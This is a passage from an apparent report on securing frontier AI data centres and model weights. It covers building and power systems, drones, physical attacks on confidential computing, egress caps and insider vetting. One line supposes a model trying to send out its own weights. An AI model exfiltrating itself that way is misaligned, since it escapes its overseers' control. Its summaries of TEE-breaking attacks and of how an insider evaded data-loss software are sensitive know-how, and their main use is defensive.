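Most data centres already follow some security standard. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (February 2026) compared several widely used standards with the needs of a data centre that one company owns and uses only to train frontier models. The standards included NIST's main security catalogues, the international standard ISO/IEC 27001, and SOC 2, a common form of security audit.

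The foundation found that these standards work well in the settings they were written for, and that many of their controls remain essential for AI. But they are designed for networks where most of the dangerous traffic crosses the edge. In a training cluster, enormous amounts of data move between accelerators inside the network, where there may be nowhere to inspect it. The standards also give too little protection to checkpoints, which are saved during training so that it can resume after a failure, even though stealing one gives a thief a portable copy of the half-trained model.

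The foundation found that, outside classified settings, data centre standards rarely recommend adequate protection against leaking signals. It also says that the systems running a building's power and cooling matter more when the attacker is a state. Developers can therefore either treat a frontier site as an ordinary data centre or write their own rules. The foundation recommends adding to NIST's catalogue, as the SL5 Standard did a month later.

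A better-known rating, from the Telecommunications Industry Association, sorts data centres into four tiers by their design, including power, cooling, spare capacity and physical security. Lee describes Tier 4 as the most resilient. A high tier is good evidence that a site can keep running when a chiller breaks, but much weaker evidence that it can keep out spies.

Lee's framework divides AI data centre security into six layers: hardware, networks and storage, models and data, software, physical access, and geopolitics. Each layer needs technical measures, company policies that require those measures, and government incentives to adopt them. The framework is useful for checking who is responsible for what, but it doesn't include physical specifications such as wall thickness. The open questions in the SL5 Standard suggest that Lee is wrong to call the technical needs "generally well known",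 at least for the top security level.

Official guidance has not yet filled the gap. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which drew on 21 experts, found no security standard specifically for AI data centres and called for one starting from current best practice. In July 2026 NIST published a draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), but it covers only the computing environment and leaves the perimeter, the building, and the power and cooling controls to a related initiative. NIST's workshop topics did include construction and physical security.

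### Power, cooling and building controls

Much of the power and cooling equipment a data centre needs to keep running stands in the yard or on the roof, where the walls around the server hall don't protect it. It is outside because generators need air and an exhaust, cooling equipment has to release heat, and transformers connect to power lines.

The right amount of backup depends on what the site does. Interrupting a public service is expensive even when nothing breaks permanently. Lee reports that a five-hour failure at Amazon Web Services in 2021, which involved no attacker, cost $34 million in revenue. Training can resume from the last checkpoint, so a training site loses some hours of work in a short power cut, but a wrecked transformer or a flooded hall may stop it for months. For such a site, protecting the equipment that takes longest to replace is probably worth more than buying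 enough generators to carry the full load. A company can do most of this itself, subject to planning and pollution permits. It can put walls around transformers, space generators apart and divide the building so that one fire doesn't set off the sprinklers everywhere.

Attackers can also damage cooling or power systems through the computers that control them. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* describes a test in which frontier AI models attacked an isolated industrial network built by the consultancy Booz Allen. The models achieved every objective, mostly by using the equipment's own protocols and default passwords. A skilled engineer could have taken the same steps, but the models needed much less time. The result suggests that operators can no longer count on a shortage of skilled attackers, although the network imitated a factory, so the test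 doesn't show that any particular data centre is vulnerable.

Help Net Security reports that, over about six months, attackers disrupted water utilities in at least seven US states and shut down a British gas-turbine plant for four days. Nobody has publicly linked these attacks to AI. A developer can separate its building controls from its other networks, change the default passwords and keep manual controls that work if the computers fail. It can also store water or help pay for the local water company's defences, but the security of the public supply still depends on the utility and its regulators.

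The SL5 Standard covers power, cooling and fire suppression in less detail than walls. Availability is one of its aims, but its rules for the building are mostly about preventing unauthorized entry and leaks of secrets. It does not yet specify how far separate secured zones may share these systems. Sharing saves money, but one fault or act of sabotage can then stop several zones at once.

### Spare parts and duplicate sites

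A developer can shorten an outage by keeping spare transformers, pumps and control units. It needs no permission, and the best time to order them is during construction, when it is already buying the same models. Spares are especially valuable for parts that come from a potential enemy. Lee says that Chinese companies make most of the transformer substations that data centres use, and warns that they could install hidden access before delivery. Spares from the same factory would prevent the delay but could also contain hidden access, so a careful buyer would inspect them or find a second supplier.

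A duplicate site protects against disasters that spare parts can't fix, but running one would be awkward for a company at SL5. Under the Standard, each group of machines with direct access to the weights must stay within one facility, and no network may link two such groups directly. Staff would have to carry large transfers, such as a new version of a model, on encrypted drives. This is manageable for a backup copy that changes every few months, but the Standard acknowledges that it may be unworkable for training one model across several sites, which requires constant exchange of data.

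### Drones and the limits of self-defence

Drones can fly over the fence, the guards and the vehicle barriers. They are also hard to detect, because radar often misses small, low-flying aircraft (gHale, *Securing Critical Infrastructure from Drones*, 2026). IT Brew's *Drones are introducing “three-dimensional” security risks* (2026) quotes a consultant who recommends scanning for the radio signals that drones use. Scanning can reveal a shop-bought drone flown by a hobbyist or a spy, but may miss a drone that follows a stored route without transmitting. Near a city, it will also produce many alerts about harmless drones. The head of a drone-defence company told IT Brew that New York has more than 14,000 anonymous drone flights a month.

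Detecting a drone is of limited use if nobody can stop it. US law treats drones as aircraft, so a company that shoots one down risks committing a federal crime, and jamming its radio link is also illegal. Congress has made exceptions for government bodies, but not for private landowners in general. Even detection requires legal advice, because although radar and cameras raise few problems, equipment that records the messages between a drone and its pilot may break wiretapping law. A company can call the police, move people indoors and protect its equipment with mesh or concrete, but disabling the drone or closing the airspace is up to the state.

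The most thorough protection a company can build for itself is a bunker. Larry Hall, who sells them, told Jones that an underground data centre costs more than $2,000 per square foot in the United States, twice as much as a new one above ground. He estimates that a shelter for an average-sized data centre would cost perhaps $200 million before power, cooling and servers, so the extra cost would be about $100 million, or 5% of the price of the $2 billion facility in Gladstone AI's sabotage example. Time may be the bigger obstacle, since Hall expects construction to take more than three years. The site would also still depend on vulnerable equipment at the surface to release the servers' heat.

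It isn't clear how much help an American developer could expect from the government. Lee says a 2024 presidential memorandum designated data centres as a critical part of US infrastructure, but New America notes that President Trump ordered a review of the memorandum in March 2025. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Invisible Backbone* says the AI sector itself has no formal status as critical infrastructure, so it lacks the information sharing and protection standards that come with that status. These statements are compatible, because a data centre can belong to a protected sector even if no one has planned for the particular dangers of AI.

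A developer depends almost entirely on the air defences of the country it builds in to stop military drones. Even if those defences succeed, falling debris can still damage a building, as may have happened in Bahrain.

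## Protecting the hardware and limiting what can leave

Walls and locks don't stop a technician who replaces faulty accelerators from reaching the machines that hold the weights. If he is working for a spy, the weights' safety depends on the machines' own protections. Hardware designers therefore try to encrypt all the data he could get by unplugging, copying or tapping components. They can't fully succeed, because a chip has to do its arithmetic on unencrypted numbers.

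### The path of the weights through a machine

An AI server contains several accelerators and an ordinary processor, the host, which runs the operating system. On a normal server, whoever controls the host can read the accelerators' memory and take the weights. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* therefore calls for accelerators that protect the weights even when an attacker controls the host.

The weights start out encrypted on a drive. A thief who takes the drive cannot use them without the keys, so the keys need better protection than the drive. The Standard puts the keys in a dedicated part of the accelerator that the host cannot read.

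The accelerator has a hardware root of trust, a small circuit with a unique secret key from the manufacturer. At startup, this circuit checks the manufacturer's signature on the firmware (the chip's built-in software) before running it. The firmware controls all the other protections, so an attacker who could replace it could turn them off. The Standard extends the signature check to every program that runs on the accelerator.

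The next safeguard is attestation, the chip's signed proof of what software it is running. During start-up, the chip computes a fingerprint of each piece of software it loads and signs the list with a secret key. The developer's key server compares these fingerprints with the correct ones and sends the decryption key for the model weights only if they match. If someone has changed even one line of the firmware, its fingerprint will differ and the weights will stay encrypted. The scheme depends on the chip's signing key staying secret.

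With memory isolation, the accelerator blocks the host from the part of accelerator memory it is about to use, and only then decrypts any data. It must encrypt the data again before restoring the host's access.

A frontier model is too big for one accelerator, so the chips constantly pass data to each other, and the Standard requires encryption on these links too. Each Nvidia Rubin chip has 3.6 terabytes a second of bandwidth to its neighbours, according to a VentureBeat article on the encryption in Rubin racks. A 2-terabyte set of weights could cross such a link in about a second.

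The weights are readable inside the accelerator. Even in a protected environment, inference operates on unencrypted data and weights, according to the security company Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs). An attacker with a good laboratory could try to open the chip and probe its memory or computing cores. Tamper detection defends against this with sensors that register when someone opens or disturbs the chip. The chip may then erase its secrets, so a false alarm could destroy a running job. The Standard calls for tamper detection wherever readable data exists, but leaves the choice of mechanism to each developer.

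An attacker may also be able to misuse programs that the accelerator is allowed to run. The host can't read the protected memory, but it still sends instructions to the accelerator, and a series of individually harmless operations might together copy the weights out. The Standard says that current products have no defence against this. In Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, the firmware checks that operations follow an approved sequence. Alternatively, engineers could merge operations into larger blocks and check each block as a whole. It is unclear whether either method suits training and research.

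It is also unclear when developers will be able to buy accelerators that meet all these requirements. New security features take years to design into a chip, so the Standard advises developers to approach chipmakers during planning for the next generation. In Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code checks depend on a protected environment in the host's processor. That environment has proved much easier to break than buyers may have assumed.

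### Attacks on confidential computing

Chipmakers sell combinations of these protections as confidential computing. The protected area of a processor is called a trusted execution environment (TEE). Intel's SGX protects part of a program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that a customer rents. Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish between using the technology to keep a customer's data confidential and using it to keep the AI model confidential.

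Gekker and colleagues say that most current work on confidential computing for AI covers inference, although training also involves sensitive data and half-finished models. They also describe a substantial gap between demonstrations and working services. One difficulty is that staff can't look inside the protected environment, which makes it harder to monitor a service or investigate an incident. VentureBeat cites a survey in which 18% of organisations used confidential computing in production and 57% were piloting it, but it covered organisations in general, few of which have anything as valuable as a frontier model to protect.

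In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three physical attacks on these products. In each, they placed a cheap device called an interposer between the processor and its memory. The attacks worked because server processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data in the same place always produces the same scrambled text. Someone watching the traffic can recognise repetitions and use them to work out secrets.

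Researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM, which uses a device that KU Leuven says cost less than 50 euros. According to The Hacker News (2025), the device behaves normally until the researchers flip a switch, then redirects memory traffic and lets them corrupt or replay protected data. WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only observes memory traffic. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the attack extracted a key that SGX uses for attestation.

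Members of the WireTap team then attacked servers with DDR5, a newer type of memory. Earlier work had put the cost of the equipment for this kind of attack at around $170,000, but they built theirs for under $1,000 with second-hand parts and simple tools (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, *TEE.fail*, 2026).

| Attack | Protections broken | Memory | Equipment cost | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | SGX, SEV-SNP | DDR4 | Under €50 | Corrupted or replayed protected data |
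| WireTap | SGX | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Extracted an attestation key |
| TEE.fail | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Forged attestations for Intel systems and extracted signing keys from an AMD one |

The forged attestations matter most for AI, because a developer that sends its weights to any machine with a valid attestation could be sending them to a thief. With one stolen Intel key, Chuang and colleagues could sign a false attestation on any processor. The forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that they gave one forgery nonsensical fingerprints, and it still passed at Intel's highest level of trust. They also presented a genuine Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own while running AI programs with no protection.

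The attacks have limits. All three require physical access to the server, and for TEE.fail the researchers also modified its operating system. Nobody used them to extract a frontier model's weights. They targeted the host's memory, which comes on removable modules, but modern AI accelerators keep the weights in memory that is much harder to tap because it is inside the same package as the chip.

### Why chipmakers exclude physical attack

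Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the method extends to its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and to Xeon 6, but says that such attacks remain outside its guarantees. AMD takes the same position. SC Media reports that neither company plans to issue a fix. Intel has indicated that it can't change the memory encryption in existing processors with an update, so Chuang and colleagues expect this kind of attack to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

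Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) notes that the threat models for confidential computing have always excluded physical attacks. Chipmakers designed the server products to stop malicious software, or an administrator who misuses their control of the system, in data centres where the operator guards the machines. Protecting memory against someone with an interposer is possible but expensive. Intel's earlier version of SGX, for personal computers, had stronger memory encryption but covered only 512 megabytes. Intel gave up some of that strength to cover a terabyte, which was probably sensible for most customers because hacking is a greater risk to them than physical intrusion.

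Confidential computing is less worthwhile for a frontier developer that rents its machines. KU Leuven describes the technology as designed to shield data even from the cloud provider, but the provider's staff have the easiest physical access to the machines. (How much access cloud providers have to Anthropic's weights is already disputed.) Since the attacks, some services have begun to check where a processor is as well as what it is running. They accept attestations only from secure cloud sites, or only from a list of individual processors in places they trust. These checks make forged attestations less useful, but they also bring back the dependence on guards and locks that confidential computing was supposed to reduce. A developer can reasonably use confidential computing against remote hackers and dishonest administrators, but shouldn't count on it to protect weights in a building the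 developer doesn't trust.

### Capping the data that can leave

A model's weights are far larger than its answers, so a developer can also protect them by giving the outgoing connection enough bandwidth for the answers but far too little for the weights. This egress limit works even if an undetected attacker controls every program on the protected machines, provided that separate hardware enforces it. The same limit applies if the model itself tries to send its weights out.

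As an illustration, take a set of weights of 2 terabytes, which is 16 trillion bits:

- At 100 megabits a second, copying it out takes 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours.
- At 1 megabit a second, it takes 16 million seconds, or about 185 days.

A thief could complete the faster copy over a long weekend. The slower copy would take half a year, during which the developer could discover the theft, and the model may be out of date by the time the thief finishes.

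These figures assume that the thief sends the file at its original size over one connection, at full capacity and without interruption. Compressing the weights to half their size would reduce 185 days to about 93. Sending the original file over ten such connections at once would take about 19 days. A thief who used only 1% of one connection's capacity to avoid notice would need about 51 years.

The limit must also be high enough for legitimate use. At six characters a word, 1 megabit a second carries about 20,000 words of plain text a second, which should be plenty for a company's own researchers. A public service with a million people reading answers at once, at five words a second each, would need 240 megabits a second. A thief who could use all of that capacity could take the weights in under 19 hours. Egress limits are therefore much more useful for models that a developer keeps for internal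 use.

The SL5 Standard places every machine with direct access to the weights in a Weight Enclave, an isolated group with a hardware cap on its outgoing traffic. The enclave is part of a larger internal network that has no connection to the outside world. To stay under the cap, a developer could strip out a model's intermediate reasoning, combine results before sending them, or send only a plan for an experiment and let a weaker model outside the enclave carry it out. The Standard acknowledges that the cap works only if the model is much larger than the outputs people need, and it hasn't yet settled on any figures for it.

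A cap on network traffic doesn't stop someone from carrying data out on a drive. Staff would already be carrying large amounts of data between enclaves on encrypted drives, so the developer has to control the drives and their keys as strictly as the network. A thief who copies one of these drives then needs only its key, which is small enough to pass through any cap in an instant. Valuable know-how is also small enough to pass through this way.

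An attacker might also hide small pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers over a long period, or send them out in short bursts through several routes. The developer therefore has to track the total data that leaves and look for unusual patterns. The cap on outgoing data mainly gives it time to do so.

The network rules also make research harder. Only code that the developer has tested and signed may run inside an enclave, so researchers studying the model's internal workings can't try out commands as they go. Outside the enclaves the rules are looser, and AI models can run experimental code in confined environments. Traffic between buildings passes through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose it. Even so, the Standard leaves open whether a long-distance connection can withstand a state's best attackers.

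### RAND's secure inference data centre

RAND's design for data centres that only run finished models, published in August 2026, is more drastic. It divides the site's computers into partitions, so that breaking into one doesn't give an attacker the rest, and uses data diodes, the one-way links described earlier. Requests going in and answers coming out would need separate one-way paths. This makes remote hacking much harder, since a hacker usually needs to send commands and see the results over the same connection. However, a diode controls the direction of traffic but not the amount, so weights could still leave through an outgoing one unless something else limits or checks what passes.

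RAND uses formal methods for the most critical parts and for the rules by which partitions exchange data. Engineers write down a property, such as "no data passes from this partition to that one", and prove mathematically that it holds for the design in every possible case, whereas ordinary testing covers only the cases somebody tries. Such proofs are practical only for fairly simple components, which is one reason the design leaves out every feature it doesn't need. A proof doesn't cover a property that nobody thought to write down, or a component that someone has physically altered.

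The drawback is mostly inconvenience. RAND accepts that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access rule out many uses. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) describes a very similar approach. Comer, who works at RAND, and Young began with the steps needed to run an AI data centre and removed everything unnecessary. The resulting site has no networking, few staff and strict control over anything physical that enters. Its service is intermittent, so users have to tolerate delays. Comer and Young think the usual method, adding security controls to a general-purpose data centre, has "limited upside".

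Because the software is fixed, even an urgent correction needs a controlled procedure. With few people on site, a broken accelerator may also stay broken for longer, so the operator has to buy more spare capacity. An intelligence agency that sends in a batch of documents and collects the analysis later could accept these limits, but a company running a popular chatbot could not. Long delays would also make the service of little use in many of the emergencies for which RAND recommends the design. RAND considers the technology proven but urges others to begin detailed design and prototyping, so the claim that the parts will work together still needs testing.

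### The secure weight module

Gekker and colleagues apply a similar idea to a single device. Their secure weight module (SWM) would store the weights and do all the computing inside one tamper-resistant enclosure. It would run only the fixed operations that inference requires, with no operating system or general-purpose instructions. The developer would load the weights into memory that can be written only once, and fixed pathways would keep them apart from the memory for questions and answers. A separate monitor would raise an alarm if the chip did anything other than its fixed operations.

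Companies already use hardware security modules to protect encryption keys in a similar way. But those modules contain fairly simple chips, while an SWM would need the power of a full GPU. Existing standards for tamper resistance also don't explicitly address state attackers. Gekker and colleagues cite estimates from leading firms that resistance to such attackers will take 18 months to four years to develop, and they expect the complete module to be several years away. They want the security features to slow the model by less than about 10%.

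The two proposals protect against different failures. RAND's data centre depends heavily on keeping people away from the machines, so it is much less useful once a skilled intruder or a dishonest technician is inside. An SWM should keep the weights safe even when such a person has physical access to it, which would make it attractive for rented space or sites abroad. Gekker and colleagues suggest that it might also help countries verify an agreement about who may use a model. But it requires a new chip, and engineers can't easily correct a mistake in the silicon after installing thousands of copies. Whoever holds the keys that authorise updates also becomes an obvious target. A developer that needs protection before 2028 would do better to start with RAND's data centre.

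Like RAND's data centre, an SWM would cover only inference, so a thief could still try to steal the same weights from the training site, where they are stored on ordinary machines. He could also try distillation, collecting a model's answers and training another model to imitate them. Gekker and colleagues call distillation an open problem for many uses. A developer can hide the model's reasoning, add noise to its output or watch for suspicious patterns of questions, but the first two also make the answers less useful to honest customers.

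## Employees, contractors and suppliers

People have to repair the accelerators, load the weights and hold the keys, so every barrier around a frontier model must let some people through. An insider already has a badge and a password from the company, so he doesn't need to climb the fence or break the encryption. A developer can respond by choosing its staff more carefully, or by arranging the work so that it relies less on trusting any one person, and the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* takes both approaches.

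### Five levels of staff sensitivity

The Standard assigns every job in the company one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, according to how much access the job gives to the weights and to critical infrastructure. Higher sensitivity levels carry stricter obligations. These levels are separate from RAND's SL1 to SL5, and a company at SL5 would have staff at all five sensitivity levels.

| Level | Checks and monitoring | What the employee agrees to |
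|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 (ordinary corporate access) and SenL-2 | Background questionnaire, periodic criminal-record checks, account audits | Confidentiality and monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Closer monitoring | Reporting foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Interviews with the employee and with referees | Giving notice of travel, accepting two-person approval |
| SenL-5 (custodians of the weights) | The same interviews, intensive monitoring of work on restricted systems | Special custodian procedures, restrictions after leaving |

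Vetting starts with a long questionnaire modelled on SF-86, the US government's form for national security jobs. The company checks the answers against sources it can lawfully use, and repeats the screening every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5. Screening can expose a false CV or an undeclared business abroad, but not a plan the employee hasn't formed yet, so the company also rescreens people when they move to a more sensitive job or when monitoring finds a warning sign.

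Need-to-know access limits the damage someone can do after passing vetting. An engineer who maintains the cooling system has no reason to open a folder of chip designs, so his account shouldn't have access to it. Researchers' access is harder to restrict in this way because they learn from each other's work. In *Security*, a talk on data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) said that the extreme separation typical of US government programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity too much. Research ideas are especially hard to contain because, as RAND notes, they are spread across code, documents and people's heads.

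Only SenL-5 staff may enter the secured zone unescorted. Everyone else, including SenL-4 employees and suppliers' technicians, needs a SenL-5 escort who stays with them throughout, and the company logs everything they do. The escort has to understand the work, because a guard who doesn't can stop a technician from photographing a screen but probably won't notice an extra chip on a replacement board.

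The two-person rule is the strongest of these safeguards because it still works when one trusted person is a spy. Two authorised people must be in the secured zone at all times. Sensitive operations on the weights require two approvals, at least one from a SenL-5 custodian. A developer can enforce the two approvals by splitting a cryptographic key between two people so that neither part works alone.

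Suppose that 20 people can each reach the weights alone, and that each has a 1% chance of working for a spy. The chance that at least one of them does is about 18%. If a theft takes two of them, the chance falls to about 1.7%, and the two would still have to find each other. These figures assume that the risks are independent, but a state that has blackmailed one custodian may well try a second. A busy colleague may also approve requests without reading them. NIST suggests rotating the approval duty to make collusion harder, and warns companies to consider emergencies in which waiting for a second person could be dangerous.

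Monitoring is meant to catch what the other safeguards miss, such as an employee who downloads far more than the job requires. The Standard adopts NIST's requirement for an insider threat programme, in which the security, legal and personnel departments share information. NIST says there is compelling evidence that a pattern of grievances and conflicts with colleagues often comes before some kinds of insider crime.

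When someone leaves, the company should cancel their badge and passwords, collect their devices and review what they copied in the preceding months. No procedure can make a person forget what they know. Post-employment restrictions at SenL-5 can discourage a custodian from going straight to a competitor, but they do little against someone who intends to move abroad.

### Whether a company can vet its own staff

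The Standard describes its scheme as the strongest feasible private approximation of a government clearance, and leaves open whether that is enough for SL5. It probably isn't, at least for the most sensitive jobs, because a company can consult public records, referees and the applicant, but can't check intelligence files for meetings with known foreign agents. A capable state can also give its recruit a convincing history.

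The Standard suggests that companies may need classified contracts, arrangements for sharing information, or new laws. According to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a US presidential memorandum in June 2026 told the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies, and listed help with vetting staff as one possible form of assistance. Nevo includes personnel security in his proposed national programme.

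Thiergart considers US clearance processes too slow for the AI industry. An opening statement at a Senate Intelligence Committee hearing (2024) traced the old vetting system to the 1940s and 1950s and said that its paper files and in-person checks had made people wait "way too long". The government had by then spent almost a decade reforming that system, so present delays may be shorter. It would be sensible for the government to check the few people who can move the weights and for the company to vet everyone else.

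### The Linwei Ding case

Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 to write software for the data centres where it trains and runs AI models. In March 2024, prosecutors alleged that Ding had begun copying confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account on 21 May 2022 and had uploaded more than 500 within a year (Justice Department, *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*). They said he got past Google's data-loss prevention software by pasting the contents into Apple Notes on his work laptop, turning the notes into PDFs and uploading those.

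Meanwhile, a Chinese start-up offered to make Ding its chief technology officer. He spent five months in China from October 2022, where he attended investor meetings, and later founded his own AI company without telling Google. In December 2023, while he was in China, another employee allegedly scanned his badge at the entrance to a Google building so that the records showed him at work in the United States. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that, according to prosecutors, an intern did this several times.

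In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft*, he took more than 2,000 pages covering Google's own AI chips, its GPU systems, a custom network card and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The trade secrets in the verdict were hardware and software designs and did not include model weights.

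Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that a judge threw out Ding's espionage convictions in August. He found too little evidence that Ding, when he took the files, knew or intended that this would benefit the Chinese government. The trade-secret convictions remained. On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and more than $189,000 in restitution, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Reports differ on the fine. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, gives $2,500, but Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology* gives $25,000.

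Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the United States also sanctioned five Chinese entities connected with him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

The table matches each step with the safeguard most likely to have exposed it.

| Step | Safeguard | Weakness of the safeguard |
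|---|---|---|
| Involvement with Chinese companies from mid-2022 | Rules on foreign contacts and second jobs, repeat screening | Relies on honest reporting, or on the company finding foreign records |
| Copying files to a personal account | Need-to-know limits, a block on uploads to personal accounts | Researchers need many files, and a determined thief can photograph a screen |
| Five months in China | Notice of travel, compared with login records | A long family visit looks much the same |
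| A colleague using his badge | An entrance that demands a second proof of identity | Slow for a large office |
| Downloading the files to his own computer, less than two weeks before he resigned | A review of his earlier uploads | The files had already left Google's internal network |

Vetting Ding when he was hired would probably have found nothing, because the alleged theft began about three years later. The two-person rule wouldn't have helped much either, because the Standard applies it mainly to weights, keys and the secured zone, and Ding was copying documents on a laptop. Blocking uploads to personal accounts looks like the best single safeguard, since it doesn't depend on anyone suspecting him. The false badge records came at least seven months after the last alleged upload, so better door controls might have exposed his absence but wouldn't have prevented the theft.

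The case also suggests that developers shouldn't count on the courts to deter insiders. The standard sentencing range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too low for what Ding had done. Someone hoping to build a company on stolen designs may think that risk worth taking.

### From the factory to the rack

A supplier's employee can compromise a developer's security without visiting its sites. Each stage of an accelerator's life, from design to disposal, offers a different opportunity. A chip designer could add a hidden function. A factory worker could alter the chip during manufacture, and the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* warns that such a change could bypass every other security mechanism. An assembler could fit a counterfeit part to the board, or a thief could swap the whole unit in a warehouse. After installation, a repairer could install a compromised component. A discarded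 machine may still contain secrets.

The Standard's first measure is to choose suppliers carefully and keep checking them. The developer keeps a list of suppliers, ranked by how critical their parts are, and buys from approved bidders and manufacturers. It screens outside engineers who work on critical parts and assigns them sensitivity levels, as it does its own staff. Contracts must hold subcontractors to the same security requirements, and checks extend as far as fourth- and fifth-tier suppliers. The US government also has a Trusted Foundry programme of approved chipmakers, but private companies can use it only when working on a government contract.

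The developer inspects each delivery before accepting it, testing a sample of the accelerators to confirm that the host can't read protected memory, that attestation works and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. The Standard also calls for X-rays, materials analysis and electrical tests on critical components before first use and periodically afterwards. A change in packaging or factory location is a reason to inspect more closely.

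Random sampling is much better at detecting a flaw in every chip than at detecting a few altered chips. Suppose a spy has altered 10 accelerators in a delivery of 10,000. If the developer inspects 100 at random, it has about a 10% chance of picking at least one of the altered ones. It would have to inspect about 2,600 for a 95% chance, and the inspectors would still have to recognise the alteration. Developers should therefore inspect every part that could expose the weights or keys, where they can afford to.

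Varied sourcing means buying from more than one supplier. It protects against shortages, and it can also protect secrets when one supplier's part still works as a safeguard if the other's fails. Suppose each of two suppliers independently has a 5% chance of shipping altered parts. If data has to pass through an encryption device from each supplier in turn, the protection fails only if both devices are bad, which has a 0.25% chance. But if the developer fills half its racks with each supplier's accelerators, and a single bad one can leak the weights, the chance that the weights are exposed rises from 5% with one supplier to 9.75%. A second accelerator supplier may therefore help keep the site running but make the weights less secure. The choice is limited because few companies make frontier accelerators, and the Standard calls for variety only where feasible.

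Suppliers may also keep a connection to their equipment after installing it. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026) lists these connections, along with investors and customers, among the routes for foreign adversaries. It cites an October 2026 attack on refrigeration controllers at hundreds of French supermarkets, which had to discard stock after temperatures rose. It advises developers to find out who can see or control such systems before buying them, when changes are still cheap.

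### Shared data centres

Many companies rent racks in a building shared with other tenants, an arrangement called colocation. The commentary *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* warns that American and Chinese companies are leasing space in the same buildings, so an American company could be training its most advanced models inches from a Chinese tenant that must obey China's intelligence laws. Short-term local contractors constantly replace servers in these buildings. Despite the cameras and keycard doors, one of them could plant a listening device near another tenant's rack or install an altered part.

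According to the commentary, colocation accounts for more than 90% of public data centres worldwide but only about a fifth of computing capacity, so most shared sites are probably fairly small. Frontier training runs need whole halls of accelerators, so other tenants nearby are more likely to be a problem for inference, especially abroad, where a company may rent a little space in many cities to answer users quickly. The commentary also describes tampering as much easier overseas, away from American oversight.

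A locked cage around the racks prevents casual entry by other tenants, but it doesn't block signals or protect the shared power and cooling. Confidential computing helps against software attacks by other tenants, but its guarantees don't cover physical attacks. A developer that follows the SL5 Standard would need its own walled zone inside the building and its own escorts for every repair, which would remove much of the saving from sharing. It would be simpler to keep the most valuable weights out of shared buildings and run weaker models there.

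### What vetting and monitoring cost

Completed questionnaires are a security risk because a blackmailer could use what they record about employees' debts, relationships and foreign relatives. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people, including completed SF-86 forms. A company that uses a similar form has to protect the answers almost as carefully as its model weights.

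Privacy law limits how a company can screen and monitor workers. In California, an employer that hires an outside investigator to check a candidate must tell the candidate what the inquiry covers, get written permission and offer a copy of the report. Just Security cites Senate testimony that these rules can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a company wouldn't want to show a suspected spy its counterintelligence assessment. It suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information and send the company only a recommendation. But an innocent candidate would then have no way to correct a mistake. The Standard leaves open how much monitoring is feasible in California and Illinois.

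Excluding people by nationality would be disruptive and imprecise. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it suspended access worldwide, and its own foreign employees lost access too. The department lifted the controls after less than three weeks. Such a ban might not have covered Ding, who became a permanent resident in 2021, because US export law doesn't count permanent residents as foreign persons.

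Just Security recommends looking at a person's conduct and contacts instead, such as regular travel to certain countries or continuing business there, with deeper checks for people who have more access. Ding's undeclared companies would have been relevant under that test. The test is fairer than a ban, but it still burdens an honest researcher whose parents live in China more than one whose parents live in Ohio. Companies can reduce the unfairness by asking everyone at a given sensitivity level the same questions and letting people appeal.

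Hiring also slows. Where export law requires a licence, each application covers one person, and the employee has to stay away from the controlled work until the application is decided. A strong candidate may take another job in the meantime. The Standard allows provisional access during vetting if the company adds other controls.

Monitoring can damage trust because most of its alarms will be false. In a company of 3,000 people with one thief, a system that wrongly flags 2% of honest staff will flag about 60 innocent people. If investigators treat them all as suspects, they may create some of the resentment that the monitoring is meant to detect. NIST cautions that using personnel records for such monitoring raises serious privacy concerns, and it advises involving lawyers.

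Whistleblowers are especially likely to come under suspicion. An employee who believes the company is hiding a danger may quarrel with managers, copy documents as evidence and contact outsiders, as a disgruntled spy might. US law protects someone who gives a trade secret to a government official in confidence to report a suspected violation of the law, but a reckless decision about an AI model may be legal, and reporting it may then be unprotected. Companies should therefore provide a reporting channel that the insider threat team can't read, and require approval from outside the security department before anyone investigates a person who has used it. Good security also depends on employees who report problems. In the OpenAI case that Gladstone AI described, the company allegedly took months to deal with an employee's report of a weakness that could expose the model weights.

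## What nuclear, biological and chemical sites do

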